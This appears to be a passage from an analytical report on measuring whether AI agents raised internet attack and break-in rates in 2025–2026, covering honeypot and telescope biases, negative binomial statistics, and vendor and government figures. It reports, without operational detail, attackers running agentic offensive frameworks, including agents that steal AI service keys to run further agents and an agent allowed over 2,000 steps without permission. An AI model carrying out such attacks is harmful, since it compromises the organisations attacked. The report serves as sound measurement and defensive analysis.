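A sensor's location also affects which scans it records. Telnet was the most common target for scanners that only the San Diego or only the Dutch telescope detected. Among scanners that only the cloud telescope detected, Telnet ranked 20th and the port for encrypted websites ranked first. If a research group moved its sensors from a university to a cloud provider, it would record fewer scans for Telnet and more for business software, even if no scanner had changed its behaviour.

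The choice of cloud provider also affects the results. On average, two regions of the same provider shared 35% of their combined source addresses, compared with 29% for two providers in the same region. Spreading sensors over many countries therefore doesn't make them representative if one provider hosts them all.

Of the 941,000 scanners that the three telescopes identified, only 0.6% appeared at all three. Degen, Kempen and colleagues got a very different figure from the same month in *Through a Smaller Lens*. They used the San Diego and Dutch telescopes again but replaced the cloud telescope with Merit's, took a block of the same size from each, and counted every source rather than only those above a threshold. Within a single hour, 37% of the sources had contacted all three blocks. Both figures are valid, but a count of scanners means little unless the reader knows how it was made.

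Dividing the number of sources by the number of addresses doesn't correct for a telescope's size. At Merit, Degen and colleagues found a median of 28.5 sources per address per hour in blocks of 256 addresses, but 1.2 in blocks of 65,536. Most sources that reach one part of a large block also reach other parts, but each is counted only once. So when Merit shrank its telescope, sources per address would have risen even if scanning had stayed the same. Packets per address is a more reliable measure because it includes every packet.

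### Research scanners, forged sources and changing sensors

In 2025, 55% of the packets at NICT's telescope seemed to come from organisations scanning for research or business, down from 60% in 2024. NICT could name the organisation behind 34% of all packets. It attributed the other 21% to unidentified research scanners, using a rule that covers any address that contacts at least 30 ports and sends at least 300,000 packets in a day.

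The total number of packets rose by only 2%, but the number left after removing research scans rose by about 15%, from roughly 273 billion to 315 billion. NICT calls these remaining packets attack-related traffic, so the figures seem to show a substantial rise in attacks.

But packets from unidentified research scanners fell by 66 billion over the same year, more than the 42 billion rise in the remainder. If some of those scanners had spread their work over more addresses, each address could have stayed below NICT's limit of 300,000 packets a day, and NICT would have counted their traffic as attacks. There is no evidence that this happened, but it could explain the whole rise. Analysts can test this explanation by checking whether the rise still appears under a different limit.

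Forged source addresses make counts of sources unreliable. In one week of data from San Diego, Degen and colleagues found and removed two bursts of forged traffic, in which the number of sources reached 79 and 18 times its average. GreyNoise found that one network had more than 140,000 new addresses, nearly all of them possible forgeries, and classed none as malicious. The cloud company UCLOUD had only 1,746 new addresses, but 663 of them were malicious, and UCLOUD's sessions rose from 9.7 million to 55.4 million in one week.

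The source address of an exploit attempt is much harder to forge if the attacker has to complete a TCP connection. The server replies to that address, so an attacker who forges it normally never receives the reply and can't complete the connection.

The sensors also change. In 2021 GreyNoise had about 700 sensors at 13 hosting providers. It could not choose their addresses, and it replaced them regularly. Some sensors received far more hits than others. In one of the periods that Zhan and colleagues studied, the quietest address in a single honeypot network averaged 32 attacks an hour and the busiest averaged 1,810. Replacing a few quiet addresses with busy ones could raise the average across all sensors.

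A per-sensor average corrects for the number of sensors but not for their locations. JPCERT/CC's *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Oct-Dec 2025)* (2026) compares sensors that have one address each. Those outside Japan received more packets on average than those inside it, so adding foreign sensors would raise the overall average.

Another problem is that cloud companies reuse addresses, so a new cloud sensor receives traffic meant for the address's previous user. This traffic fades as other computers stop trying to reach that user. Kempen and colleagues saw traffic per address at their telescope fall by about a fifth in two and a half weeks, and they attribute at least part of the fall to this effect. A provider that keeps replacing its cloud sensors will always have some of this leftover traffic in its data.

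The traffic an IPv6 sensor receives can depend more on how its owner announces its addresses to the rest of the internet than on what attackers do. *A Detailed Measurement View on IPv6 Scanners and Their Adaption to BGP Signals* (2025) reports that announcing smaller, more specific address blocks attracted 286% more traffic.

Sensors can also lose data when they are busiest. Männel (2025), in *Monitoring and Understanding the Data Collected by the UCSD-NT*, showed that the San Diego telescope dropped packets from sources outside the United States during large scans from inside it, because it could not keep up. Those sources therefore seemed to become less active. *Lessons Learned from Operating a Large Network Telescope* (2025) describes how to find such faults by checking whether well-known scans by other organisations appear in the data as expected. If a scan that covers every address seems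 to have missed a tenth of them, the fault is probably in the telescope.

### Counts that come in bursts

A sound comparison uses the same sensors, running the same software at the same addresses, in both periods. Analysts should leave out the first weeks of any new cloud sensor and any day on which a sensor failed. They should also choose the services, the dates and the rule for what counts as an exploit attempt before looking at the results. Otherwise they could pick the services where attacks happened to rise.

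Detecting a change in the attack rate requires a statistical model that allows for bursts. Under the Poisson distribution, the variance of a count equals its mean, so a honeypot network that averages 31,000 attacks an hour would have a standard deviation of about 176, or 0.6% of the mean. Zhan and colleagues measured hourly attacks on 166 honeypot addresses over 220 days in 2010 and 2011 and found a standard deviation between 41% and 98% of the mean, depending on the period. In the most extreme hour, attackers guessing SSH passwords drove the count to 196,210, nearly ten times that period's average.

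The usual alternative is the negative binomial distribution, which lets the underlying rate itself vary from day to day. Its variance is

variance = *μ* + *φμ*²

where *μ* is the mean and *φ* measures the extra variation. As *Evidence synthesis for count distributions based on heterogeneous and incomplete aggregated data* (2013) explains, the square root of *φ* is the underlying rate's standard deviation as a share of its mean. If the rate varies by 40%, *φ* is 0.16. With a mean of 1,000 attempts a day, the standard deviation is then about 401, whereas the Poisson model would put it at 32.

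Researchers already use this model for similar problems. *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (2025) describes it as a method for detecting disease outbreaks. *Statistical Models for the Number of Successful Cyber Intrusions* (2019) applied it to computer break-ins and found about three times as much variation as a Poisson model allows, enough to make the Poisson model's error estimates unreliable.

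Even a negative binomial model can give too much weight to one large burst. In the ten days of Merit data that Ismail and colleagues analysed, a single network sent more than 5 million packets in one spike, almost a quarter of the total. Using the median day instead of the mean, or capping the contribution from each source, reduces the effect of such a spike on the result. But real campaigns, such as the one against PaperCut, can also be short, and a median could miss them completely. A result that appears in both the mean and the median is more convincing than one that appears in only one.

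### Comparing services that agents favour with others

Attacks were already increasing before AI agents, so a rise alone is weak evidence that agents are responsible. A better test uses the same sensors to compare attacks on services that agents are known to favour, such as AI applications, with attacks on services that they mostly ignore. Anything that raises attacks on both groups equally, such as a growing botnet or cheaper hosting, then cancels out.

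Suppose that sessions with exploit attempts rise from 200 to 300 a month in the first group and from 1,000 to 1,200 in the second. The first group has grown by a factor of 1.5 and the second by 1.2. If the first group had grown only as fast as the second, it would have reached 240 sessions. It reached 300, so the excess is

(300 ÷ 200) ÷ (1,200 ÷ 1,000) = 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25

or 25%. That is 60 sessions more than expected.

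The estimated 25% excess is less precise than it looks. If the counts followed a Poisson distribution, its 95% confidence interval would run from 3% to 52%. With three times as much variance, as in the study of break-ins, the interval would run from −11% to 76%, and the excess could easily be chance.

Attributing the excess to AI also requires several assumptions, most importantly that both groups would have grown by the same factor without AI. This assumption can fail badly if the comparison group is declining. Telnet's share of the traffic at NICT fell from 27.1% in 2023 to 14.4% in 2025. Compared with Telnet, any service whose share stayed constant would show an excess of 88% even if AI had no effect. Analysts can test the assumption on data from before agents could carry out attacks. If the ratio between the two groups often changed by 25% in those years, another 25% change is weak evidence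 of an AI effect.

The comparison is valid only if nothing else affected the first group alone. A new flaw in a popular AI application would attract ordinary scripts as well as agents, and so would an increase in its users. AWS's honeypot counts rose about ninefold for AI software and by 80% for other technologies. The same calculation gives an excess of about 400%, but scripts could have sent all of those attempts.

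The comparison also assumes that agents do not affect the second group. If agents attack both groups, the calculation will underestimate their effect. If attackers switch from the second group to the first, it will overestimate the increase, because some of the excess attacks were only redirected. Reporting each group's growth alongside the ratio would help show which is happening.

Finally, the excess has to begin when attackers started using AI. Analysts can test whether it began after ARTEX was released in July 2026, although attackers had other AI tools before then. An excess that began in 2024 would need a different explanation. The comparison alone can only show that attacks on some services grew unusually fast. Agents' own records showing that they attacked the first group and not the second would greatly strengthen the case that AI was responsible.

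### How small a rise is detectable

Bursts limit how small a change anyone can detect. For a simple comparison of average daily counts, the number of independent days needed in each period is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*v* ÷ *r*)²

Here *v* is the standard deviation of the daily counts divided by their mean, and *r* is the rise divided by the mean. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. If daily counts vary by 40% of their mean, detecting a 30% rise takes 2 × 7.84 × (0.4 ÷ 0.3)², or about 28 days of data before the change and 28 after.

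| Rise | Independent days in each period | Days in each period if neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 30 |
| 30% | 28 | 84 |
| 20% | 63 | 190 |
| 10% | 250 | 750 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Halving the size of the rise quadruples the number of days needed to detect it. Even under these favourable conditions, detecting a 5% rise takes almost three years of data on each side of the change. An analyst who wrongly assumed Poisson variation around a mean of 1,000 attempts a day would expect to detect the same rise in about a week, and would mistake many ordinary bursts for changes in the rate.

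The formula assumes that the standard deviation stays the same after the rise. If it grows in proportion to the mean, detecting a 30% rise takes about 38 days instead of 28. If limits on each source cut the standard deviation from 40% to 20% of the mean, every figure in the table falls by three-quarters.

Attack counts on neighbouring days are correlated. A botnet that is active on Monday is usually still active on Tuesday, so Tuesday's count adds less information than a count from an unrelated day. If the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.5 and halves with each further day, the analyst needs three times as many days of data as it would take if days were independent. If the correlation is 0.8 and shrinks by a fifth with each further day, the analyst needs nine times as many, or about 250 days on each side of the suspected change to detect a 30% rise.

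Correlation in attack data may fade even more slowly than that. In four of their five periods, Zhan and colleagues found long-range dependence, which means that a busy spell continues to affect counts much later. They measured it with the Hurst parameter, *H*, which is 0.5 for independent counts and approaches 1 as dependence strengthens. The error in an average over *n* days shrinks in proportion to *n* raised to the power *H* − 1. Four times as much data therefore halves the error if days are independent, but cuts it by only 29% if *H* is 0.75, which is towards the lower end of their estimates. Their counts were hourly and no period lasted more than 80 days, so the pattern may not hold for daily counts over several years.

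Adding sensors averages out differences between individual addresses, but not the variation caused by a botnet that attacks the whole internet, which raises the count at every sensor at once. A comparison group can remove that shared variation, but it adds variation of its own. If both groups vary by the same amount, the comparison reduces the number of days needed only when the correlation between their daily counts is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8, detecting a 30% excess takes about 11 days instead of 28. If the two groups vary independently, it takes 56 days.

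## What the traffic counts show

A few months of good data should be enough to detect a 30% rise in attacks. Several companies and public bodies have published counts for 2025 and 2026, and some report rises larger than 30%. But they count different events in different places, and few series continue past September 2026. The agentic framework ARTEX came out only in July, so several series end before attackers could have used it.

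### Attacks per organisation

Check Point publishes the average number of weekly attacks per organisation. IT-Online (2026) reports 2,550 for October 2026, 32% more than a year earlier but 9% fewer than in September. Figures for earlier months come from IT-Online's account of October 2025, Tredger's *GenAI risks and ransomware escalate ahead of 2026, says Check Point* (2025) and Washinmura's *Check Point Research Reports Key Cyber Threats for April 2026* (2026). The September row is calculated from the October figures and the monthly changes Check Point reported.

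| Month | Attacks per organisation per week | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,938 | +5% |
| November 2025 | 2,003 | +4% |
| April 2026 | 2,201 | +8% |
| September 2026 | about 2,800 | about +47% |
| October 2026 | 2,550 | +32% |

Most of the growth came after April, which fits the spread of agentic frameworks over the summer. In the year to October, attacks rose by at least 10% in every industry that Check Point tracks, and by 39% in Europe and 33% in North America. The breadth of the rise rules out a few heavily attacked customers as the cause, but not a large botnet or a new detection rule.

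The drop in October is harder to explain if agents are the main cause. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that security firms that respond to break-ins told Reuters their workload jumped that month. Attackers may have made fewer attempts but succeeded more often, or Check Point may be counting mostly other kinds of attack. In its accounts, IT-Online doesn't define an attack or say whether Check Point compares the same customers from year to year.

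National figures need even more caution. Weekly attacks per organisation in Angola rose by 88% in the year to October 2026, but they had fallen by 53% the year before. At 6,116, they were still below the roughly 6,900 of October 2024.

Beaming, a British company that sells internet connections to businesses, counted 203,585 attempted attacks per business in the third quarter, up 7.0%. That is about 15,500 a week, six times Check Point's October average. The two companies are probably counting different things, since British businesses are unlikely to face six times as many attacks as organisations elsewhere.

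### Traffic per address in Japan

Japan's National Police Agency publishes a figure closer to a rate per host. Its sensors recorded 13,687 suspicious accesses per address per day in the first half of 2026, up 50.7% from a year earlier, according to @IT's *ランサムウェア被害は過去最多 警察庁が明かした2026年上半期の異変* (2026). The count includes searches for vulnerabilities, so it mixes scans with exploit attempts. Jiji Press' *Ransomware Cases in Japan Hit Record High in Jan.-June* (2026) leaves out "per address", which makes the figure look like a total for all the police sensors.

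The same series rose even faster before AI agents existed. In the first half of 2019 it rose 58.8% to 3,530.8 accesses a day, many of them aimed at household devices connected to the internet, according to Jiji Press' *不審アクセス、上半期58%増* (2019). From then until the first half of 2025, the count grew by an average of about 17% a year. The rise in 2026 is therefore fast for this series but not unprecedented.

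It also came too early for ARTEX to be the cause. Check Point's figures support this, since attacks per organisation in Japan were already up 73% in April, compared with 8% worldwide. Attackers had other AI tools by then, but JPCERT/CC, which coordinates the response to security incidents in Japan, has found evidence of an older cause, hijacked devices.

JPCERT/CC's *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Jan-Mar 2026)* (2026) describes a gradual rise in packets from October 2025 at sensors inside and outside Japan, with a dip in February and a return to January's level in March. Telnet was the busiest port at five of the eight sensors it lists. Early in 2025, about 70% of the Telnet packets in its analysis of Japanese sources appeared to come from the Mirai botnet. By March 2026 that share had fallen to about 30%, because other infected devices, many of them video recorders, had become the main source.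 JPCERT/CC saw nothing from January to March 2026 that warranted a special alert.

Port 3000 was on none of JPCERT/CC's eight lists of the ten busiest ports for late 2025 and on four of them for early 2026. Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, uses that port by default and was affected by React2Shell, the flaw disclosed in December. Attackers looking for React2Shell are a plausible explanation for the change, though JPCERT/CC doesn't offer one.

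NICT's telescope shows much slower growth. It recorded 2.26 million packets per address in 2023 and 2.43 million in 2024, a rise of about 8%, and the count rose by another 3% in 2025. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026) reports that the 2025 figure is ten times that of 2015, which works out at an average of 26% a year. Unsolicited traffic at this telescope therefore grew more slowly in 2025, when agents were starting to become useful to attackers, than its average rate over the decade.

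The NICT and police figures are compatible because NICT's end in December 2025, while the police compare the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025. If traffic rose in late 2025 and stayed high, as JPCERT/CC's sensor data suggest, the rise would barely affect NICT's annual total but would raise the police figure for the whole first half of 2026.

Another JPCERT/CC series runs to September 2026, but it counts reports from people who have noticed a problem. These reports fell by 8% from the previous quarter in July to September, while reports of altered websites more than tripled, according to *サイト改ざんの報告、7〜9月は603件で前期の3倍超 JPCERT/CC四半期報告* (春夏冬, 2026).

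### Spikes at honeypots

TXOne Networks, which sells security for factories and other industrial sites, publishes monthly counts of the attempts its sensors record to exploit publicly catalogued flaws. Its *TXOne Honeypot Report* (2026) lists 100,072 attempts in January 2026, 65,092 in February and 235,673 in March. The count then fell every month, to 112,165 in June.

The trend in these figures depends on which periods are compared. Exploit attempts rose by 12% between January and June, rose by 26% between the first and second quarters, and fell by 52% between March and June. TXOne describes short spikes "rather than a steady climb". The trend also depends on what is counted. Between April and May, sessions at TXOne's honeypots nearly doubled, from 73 million to 139 million, while exploit attempts fell by 22%.

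Of the 589 flaws that attackers tried to exploit, 85% dated from before 2025. React2Shell accounted for 206,739 attempts, or 23% of the half-year's total. One new flaw in widely used software can therefore greatly raise the count, whether or not the attackers use agents.

March was also busy for NTT East, a Japanese telephone company that sells security monitoring. Its *2026年3月 セキュリティ対応状況と検知状況* (2026) shows 2.28 million intrusion alerts that month, against a monthly average of 1.67 million. Malware detections, however, were 38% below average.

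GreyNoise found a cause for part of its own increase that month. Its brief for the week of 2 to 9 March, *At The Edge Clear* (2026), attributes 52.8 million sessions to a surge across several old protocols. Many of the busiest sources behaved like Windows worms spreading from home connections in Vietnam, India, Russia and Egypt, and such worms long predate language models.

GreyNoise headlined the brief "Attackers Found the AI Stack. Everything Else Got Worse." However, it attributes most of a sixfold rise in scans of industrial systems to benign scanners, and reports that the main source of password guessing against remote desktops shrank by 99.8%. GreyNoise sells this kind of intelligence, so it has more reason to headline a surge than a collapse.

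### Totals that cannot be joined

The same brief gives a total of 279.5 million sessions for the week, more than twice the weekly average of about 128 million that GreyNoise's total for late 2025 works out to. But the March total includes known benign scanners, which the 2025 total leaves out, so comparing the two doesn't show whether malicious sessions rose or fell.

AWS's honeypot network, MadPot, recorded over 100 million interactions a day in 2023, according to AWSInsider (2023). It recorded 750 million a day in 2024, according to CRN's *Amazon Security Chief On Stopping 2.7 Trillion EC2 Attacks*, and nearly 2 billion in 2026. The count rose about twentyfold in three years, but AWS has described adding hundreds of detection rules and imitated services to the network, which would raise the count by themselves. Most interactions are also not attacks. In 2023, AWS could classify only about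 500,000 a day, or 0.5%, as malicious.

AWS's count of exploit attempts is more useful because it leaves out most scanning. Attempts on non-AI technologies rose by about 80% between the first and third quarters of 2026. Ámbito's *Paradoja de la tecnología* explains that this group covers network services, web applications, internet-connected devices and embedded systems. The count is therefore close to a measure of ordinary opportunistic attacks, but it is a total for the whole network, not a rate per sensor.

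| Series | What it counts | Latest period | Change | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point | Attacks per organisation per week | October 2026 | +32% on the year | Sells security products |
| Beaming | Attempts per business per quarter | Third quarter | +7.0% | Sells business internet connections |
| Japanese police | Suspicious accesses per address per day | First half of 2026 | +50.7% on the year | Public body |
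| NICT | Packets per address per year | 2025 | +3% on the year | Public research institute |
| JPCERT/CC | Packets per sensor | March 2026 | Level with January | Incident response centre |
| TXOne Networks | Exploit attempts per month, all sensors | June 2026 | +12% on January | Sells industrial security |
| AWS | Exploit attempts per quarter on non-AI technologies, all sensors | Third quarter of 2026 | About +80% on the first quarter | Sells cloud services |

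Much of the disagreement comes from the units. The police count suspicious accesses per address per day, and their figure is almost 40 times Check Point's count of attacks per organisation. A burst of scanning could therefore greatly raise the police figure without affecting Check Point's.

The series also cover different periods, and they look less contradictory when arranged by date, with slow growth through 2025 and faster growth at some point in 2026. The flatter series, from TXOne, NICT and JPCERT/CC, all end by June. Opportunistic attacks more likely than not rose faster in 2026 than in 2025.

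These series don't establish whether agents caused this, because none compares exploit attempts at the same sensors before and after agentic frameworks spread, and none separates agents' attempts from scripts'. The AWS study comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, since its third quarter began in the month of ARTEX's release. But it ends before October, and a rise between the first and third quarters could have begun in the spring, before the release. A monthly count from a fixed set of MadPot sensors would help settle the question.

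### Attacks on AI software

Exploit attempts on AI software at AWS's MadPot honeypots rose ninefold, the fastest growth in any of these counts. There were 6.2 million in the third quarter of 2026, or about 67,000 a day, which is still only 0.003% of MadPot's interactions.

Some of the increase comes from attackers having more flaws to exploit. Infobae reports that more than 70% of the exploits against AI that AWS identified in 2026 were new to its data, and that almost half targeted flaws published that year. A flaw published in June would normally draw no exploit attempts in the first quarter.

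Another of AWS's measurements is less sensitive to the size of its network. In 2024 a new sensor typically waited 19.5 hours for its first exploit attempt against AI software, and in 2026 it waited 107 minutes. Both are medians. If attempts arrive at random at a constant average rate, the median wait is

median wait = ln 2 ÷ rate

so a wait eleven times shorter implies a rate eleven times higher at each sensor, from just under one attempt a day to about nine. Adding sensors would not shorten the wait. New detection rules could, and so could a few scanners that revisit cloud addresses more often, because real attempts are not evenly random.

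According to Computertrends, the same figures measure the time until a sensor's first contact of any kind. Infobae's version is more plausible, because new machines normally receive unsolicited traffic within seconds. If Infobae is right, the figures are good evidence that attempts on AI software have become much more frequent.

Attackers also have more AI software to find. Censys counted 164,088 addresses running it in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, a rise of 63%. The count covers 44 products, according to Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*. The most common is n8n, found at 113,926 addresses, which people use to connect AI agents to other services. Of the n8n servers whose version is visible, 76% run a version with at least one critical flaw.

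A new product can quickly add many exposed systems. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines, had its first release with a control panel on 5 January 2026. Six days later Censys found two of these panels open to the internet, and by 7 April its count was 85,478. By contrast, the number of exposed industrial control systems rose by about 4% over two and a half years.

This growth gives attackers a reason to write exploits for AI software whether or not they use agents, but it is too small to explain the rise in attempts by itself. If attempts had grown only in proportion to the number of exposed addresses, they would have risen by at most 63%, not ninefold. The rest of the rise must come from new flaws, greater interest in the credentials these servers hold, better detection, or agents, and the published counts don't show how much each contributed.

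Smaller studies show that a few sources can easily produce a surge. Between October 2025 and January 2026, GreyNoise recorded 91,403 sessions aimed at Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own server. One 11-day campaign over the new year accounted for 80,469 of them, or 88%. Outside that campaign, GreyNoise recorded only about 100 sessions a day.

In the first full week of March, GreyNoise counted 51,801 Ollama sessions, up 38% on the week before and at a daily rate roughly equal to that of the January campaign. But requests for a server's list of models, which are scans rather than exploit attempts, rose by 374% in the same week.

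Other AI decoys have drawn real attack attempts, again from few sources. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attempts on a network of imitation AI services. More than a third came from two campaigns that used only about 30 addresses. Both campaigns targeted LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to different companies' models, and one exploited a flaw within five days of its disclosure.

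OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* describes a decoy server that offered tools to AI agents between May and July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached it, but only 24 exploited it. Uses of its tools rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July. The 24 averaged 47 recorded actions each, so fewer than 20 additional visitors could account for the whole rise.

### AI as target and AI as attacker

Most of these studies count attacks *on* AI, which don't require the attacker to use AI. For example, in late August and early September 2026, someone used an ordinary script to search honeypots for the keys that give access to paid AI models. The script ran from six Google Cloud machines and stole 53 fake credentials. Within ten seconds of each theft, according to rud.is, the thief tried to use the stolen credentials to run the cheapest model on Amazon's service.

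In the PaperCut campaign, by contrast, AI agents attacked ordinary printing software. A count of attacks on AI software would miss them but include the key thief. The ARTEX agents that Moses reported would appear both in that count and in a count of attacks by AI agents, because they attacked AI applications to steal keys and then used the keys to run more agents.

Zenity also found attackers running AI agents through its decoys, which looked like other people's unprotected AI services. One attacker directed an agent at a French online shop. The instructions let the agent take more than 2,000 steps without asking permission, although repeated commands to retry suggest that a person was also steering it. Another group ran five agents through a decoy after using up its paid credits with a model provider.

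Stolen access to AI services is the best reason to think that attacks on AI software could raise the attack rate for everyone else. At around $1 a visit, agents are too expensive to send to every exposed host, but an attacker who has taken over someone else's AI service pays nothing for the model and can afford attempts that rarely succeed. However, Zenity describes only a handful of such cases, and neither its decoys nor AWS's show how many attempts attackers have made with stolen access.

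### Agents that shop and search

Overall measured traffic from AI agents has grown far faster than any count of attacks. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) reports a finding by HUMAN Security, which sells bot-detection tools, that this traffic grew nearly eightyfold in 2025. The company based the figure on more than a quadrillion interactions on the websites of about 1,200 customers.

Agent traffic grew from a very small base. In December 2025, agents still made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, most of which came from programs collecting pages to train models or answer questions. Given agents' growth and the near tripling of total AI-driven traffic, their share a year earlier must have been around 0.06%.

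These agents were mostly doing everyday tasks for users, such as comparing the prices of running shoes. HUMAN Security found 77% of their activity on product and search pages, and the rest on account, login and payment pages. The count covers only pages on its customers' websites, so it leaves out an agent that tries an exploit on a firewall.

HUMAN Security counts some attacks separately, and they didn't follow the growth in agent traffic. Malicious scraping, the automated copying of pages by bots that disguise themselves or behave suspiciously, rose by 47%. Attacks on accounts after login quadrupled, but attempts to take over accounts fell by more than 30% over the year.

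## Whether more break-ins are happening

None of the traffic counts measures successful break-ins, so the best evidence comes from the companies that investigate them and the government agencies that victims report to. Both describe a sharp rise in autumn 2026, though they count cases and reports rather than break-ins per exposed host.

### October at the security firms

On 30 November 2026 Reuters published a survey of 16 companies that respond to break-ins, sell security technology or insure against attacks. Most had seen a large increase in October, in many cases between 30% and 100%.

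| Firm | What it counted | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls from regular customers for incident response | Fivefold | Not stated |
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | Threefold | October 2025 |
| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Threefold | Not stated |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than double | Its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | +72% | October 2025 |
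| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | About +67% | October 2025 or a similar period |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | +60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | +41% | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | +27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos | Incidents | Flat (billable hours +23%) | October 2025 |
| Huntress | Incidents | Flat | October 2025 |
| SentinelOne | Incidents and requests | Highest ever | Its whole history |
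| Palo Alto Networks | Attacks | A surge, no figure | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Incidents | A rise "across the board", no figure | Not stated |

ITPro's *Security firms face doubling in incidents thanks to AI* summarises the survey as showing that breaches had doubled. Only four companies reported a doubling or more, and two of those, GuidePoint and Wiz, counted requests for help, some of which may be false alarms.

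Seven companies compared their incidents directly with October 2025: Sygnia, Kroll, LevelBlue, Rapid7, Booz Allen, Sophos and Huntress. The median change among them is 41%. Adding Arctic Wolf, eSentire and Veeam, whose comparison periods vary, raises the median to about 63%.

Neither figure is adjusted for growth in the firms' business. A company with 41% more customers than a year earlier would handle 41% more incidents even if each customer's risk had stayed the same. Reuters also doesn't give the number of cases behind the percentages. A 27% rise could easily be chance if Booz Allen had 50 cases in October 2025, but not if it had 5,000.

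Sygnia's chief executive said that on 29 October the company turned away as many victims as it had between January and June. That number could be large, or it could be only two or three. Either way, it shows that Sygnia had as many cases as it could handle. When a firm is at capacity, its case count understates demand because it can't take new cases even if more victims call.

### What governments reported

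Britain's NCSC said on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported attackers using agentic offensive frameworks, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The frameworks searched for exposed services and tried to exploit them automatically. Some attempts succeeded, and some made services unavailable.

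The attacks used old methods. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes agents testing lists of weak passwords and abusing the interfaces that developers use to reach data. The NCSC said that attackers were mainly exploiting weaknesses left by years of neglected maintenance, rather than new flaws or known but unpatched ones. AI let them search more persistently and at low cost, and find in minutes weaknesses that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

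AI-assisted attacks can increase without the total number of attacks increasing. Few criminals had these frameworks before the summer, so the number of attacks using them was almost certain to grow. Some of the attackers may have switched to them from older tools.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) went further in an alert on 30 November, saying that the frameworks' added speed and scale had increased the number of organisations under attack and the variety of routes that attackers try. It agreed that the frameworks had not changed attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving the frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, MeriTalk reports, but it did not say how many. Its alert therefore supports a rise in attacks but does not show how large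 the rise was.

On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

The largest increase in official figures comes from Japan. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from fewer than seven to about 52. AI use is suspected in many of these breaches.

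Reports rose eightfold, but break-ins may have risen by less, because one break-in at a company that stores data for hundreds of others can lead many of its customers to file their own reports. Even so, reporting habits alone would be unlikely to produce an increase this large. NTT's chief cybersecurity strategist also told Reuters that attacks in Japan "have been skyrocketing".

New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre recorded 1,694 reports between July and September, up 50% from the previous quarter (*Cyber security incidents hit highest level in two years*, 2026). The number of potentially nationally significant incidents rose from 92 to 179. The centre linked the trend to advanced AI.

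However, NCSC NZ's *quarter three cyber security insights 2025* shows that potentially significant incidents nearly doubled between the same two quarters a year earlier, from 56 to 110. Comparing the third quarters of the two years avoids any seasonal pattern and gives smaller rises of 36% in reports and 63% in potentially significant incidents. Reported financial losses fell from NZ$12.4 million to NZ$5.9 million between those third quarters.

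Phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a password or other information, accounted for 511 of the 1,694 reports, and scams were the next largest category. Both rose, and neither requires attacking an exposed host. Reports from education rose from 13 to 43. The PaperCut campaign began on 31 August and had many victims in education, so it may have contributed, though NCSC NZ does not make that link.

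### Britain before September

The NCSC's annual figures for Britain show no general rise in the year before the frameworks spread. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* gives the totals for the year to August 2025, and ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives the next year's.

| | Year to August 2025 | Year to August 2026 | Change |
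|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the NCSC | 1,727 | 1,831 | +6% |
| Incidents that needed its support | 429 | 337 | −21% |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 | −61% |

The fall in nationally significant incidents is strange because the number had more than doubled from 89 the year before. NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents* explains that staff grade each incident by its severity and potential impact on the country, and use the grades to decide where to put resources. A change in the categories, or in how strictly staff apply them, could therefore alter the count even if attacks stayed the same. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, a trade body's summary of the 2026 review, mentions no new categories and doesn't explain the fall. The number of reports, which barely changed, is a safer guide to the trend.

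Incidents that need government support are also a small and unusual sample. The NCSC's Early Warning service notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises in the year to August 2026, about 25 for every incident the agency supported. Many supported incidents are not opportunistic. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed about 75% had links to states.

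These figures end on the day the PaperCut campaign began, so they provide no evidence for or against the autumn rise. When the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, presented them on 3 November, he said an "unprecedented rise" in incidents might come in the next few months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) adds that software companies were finding far more vulnerabilities, but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation.

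Three weeks later the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. Both statements could be true if the agents were mostly guessing passwords and finding badly configured services, because attacks could then rise without much more exploitation of newly discovered flaws. Alternatively, the annual review may have gone to print too early to include reports of the autumn's incidents.

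### Whether agents caused the rise

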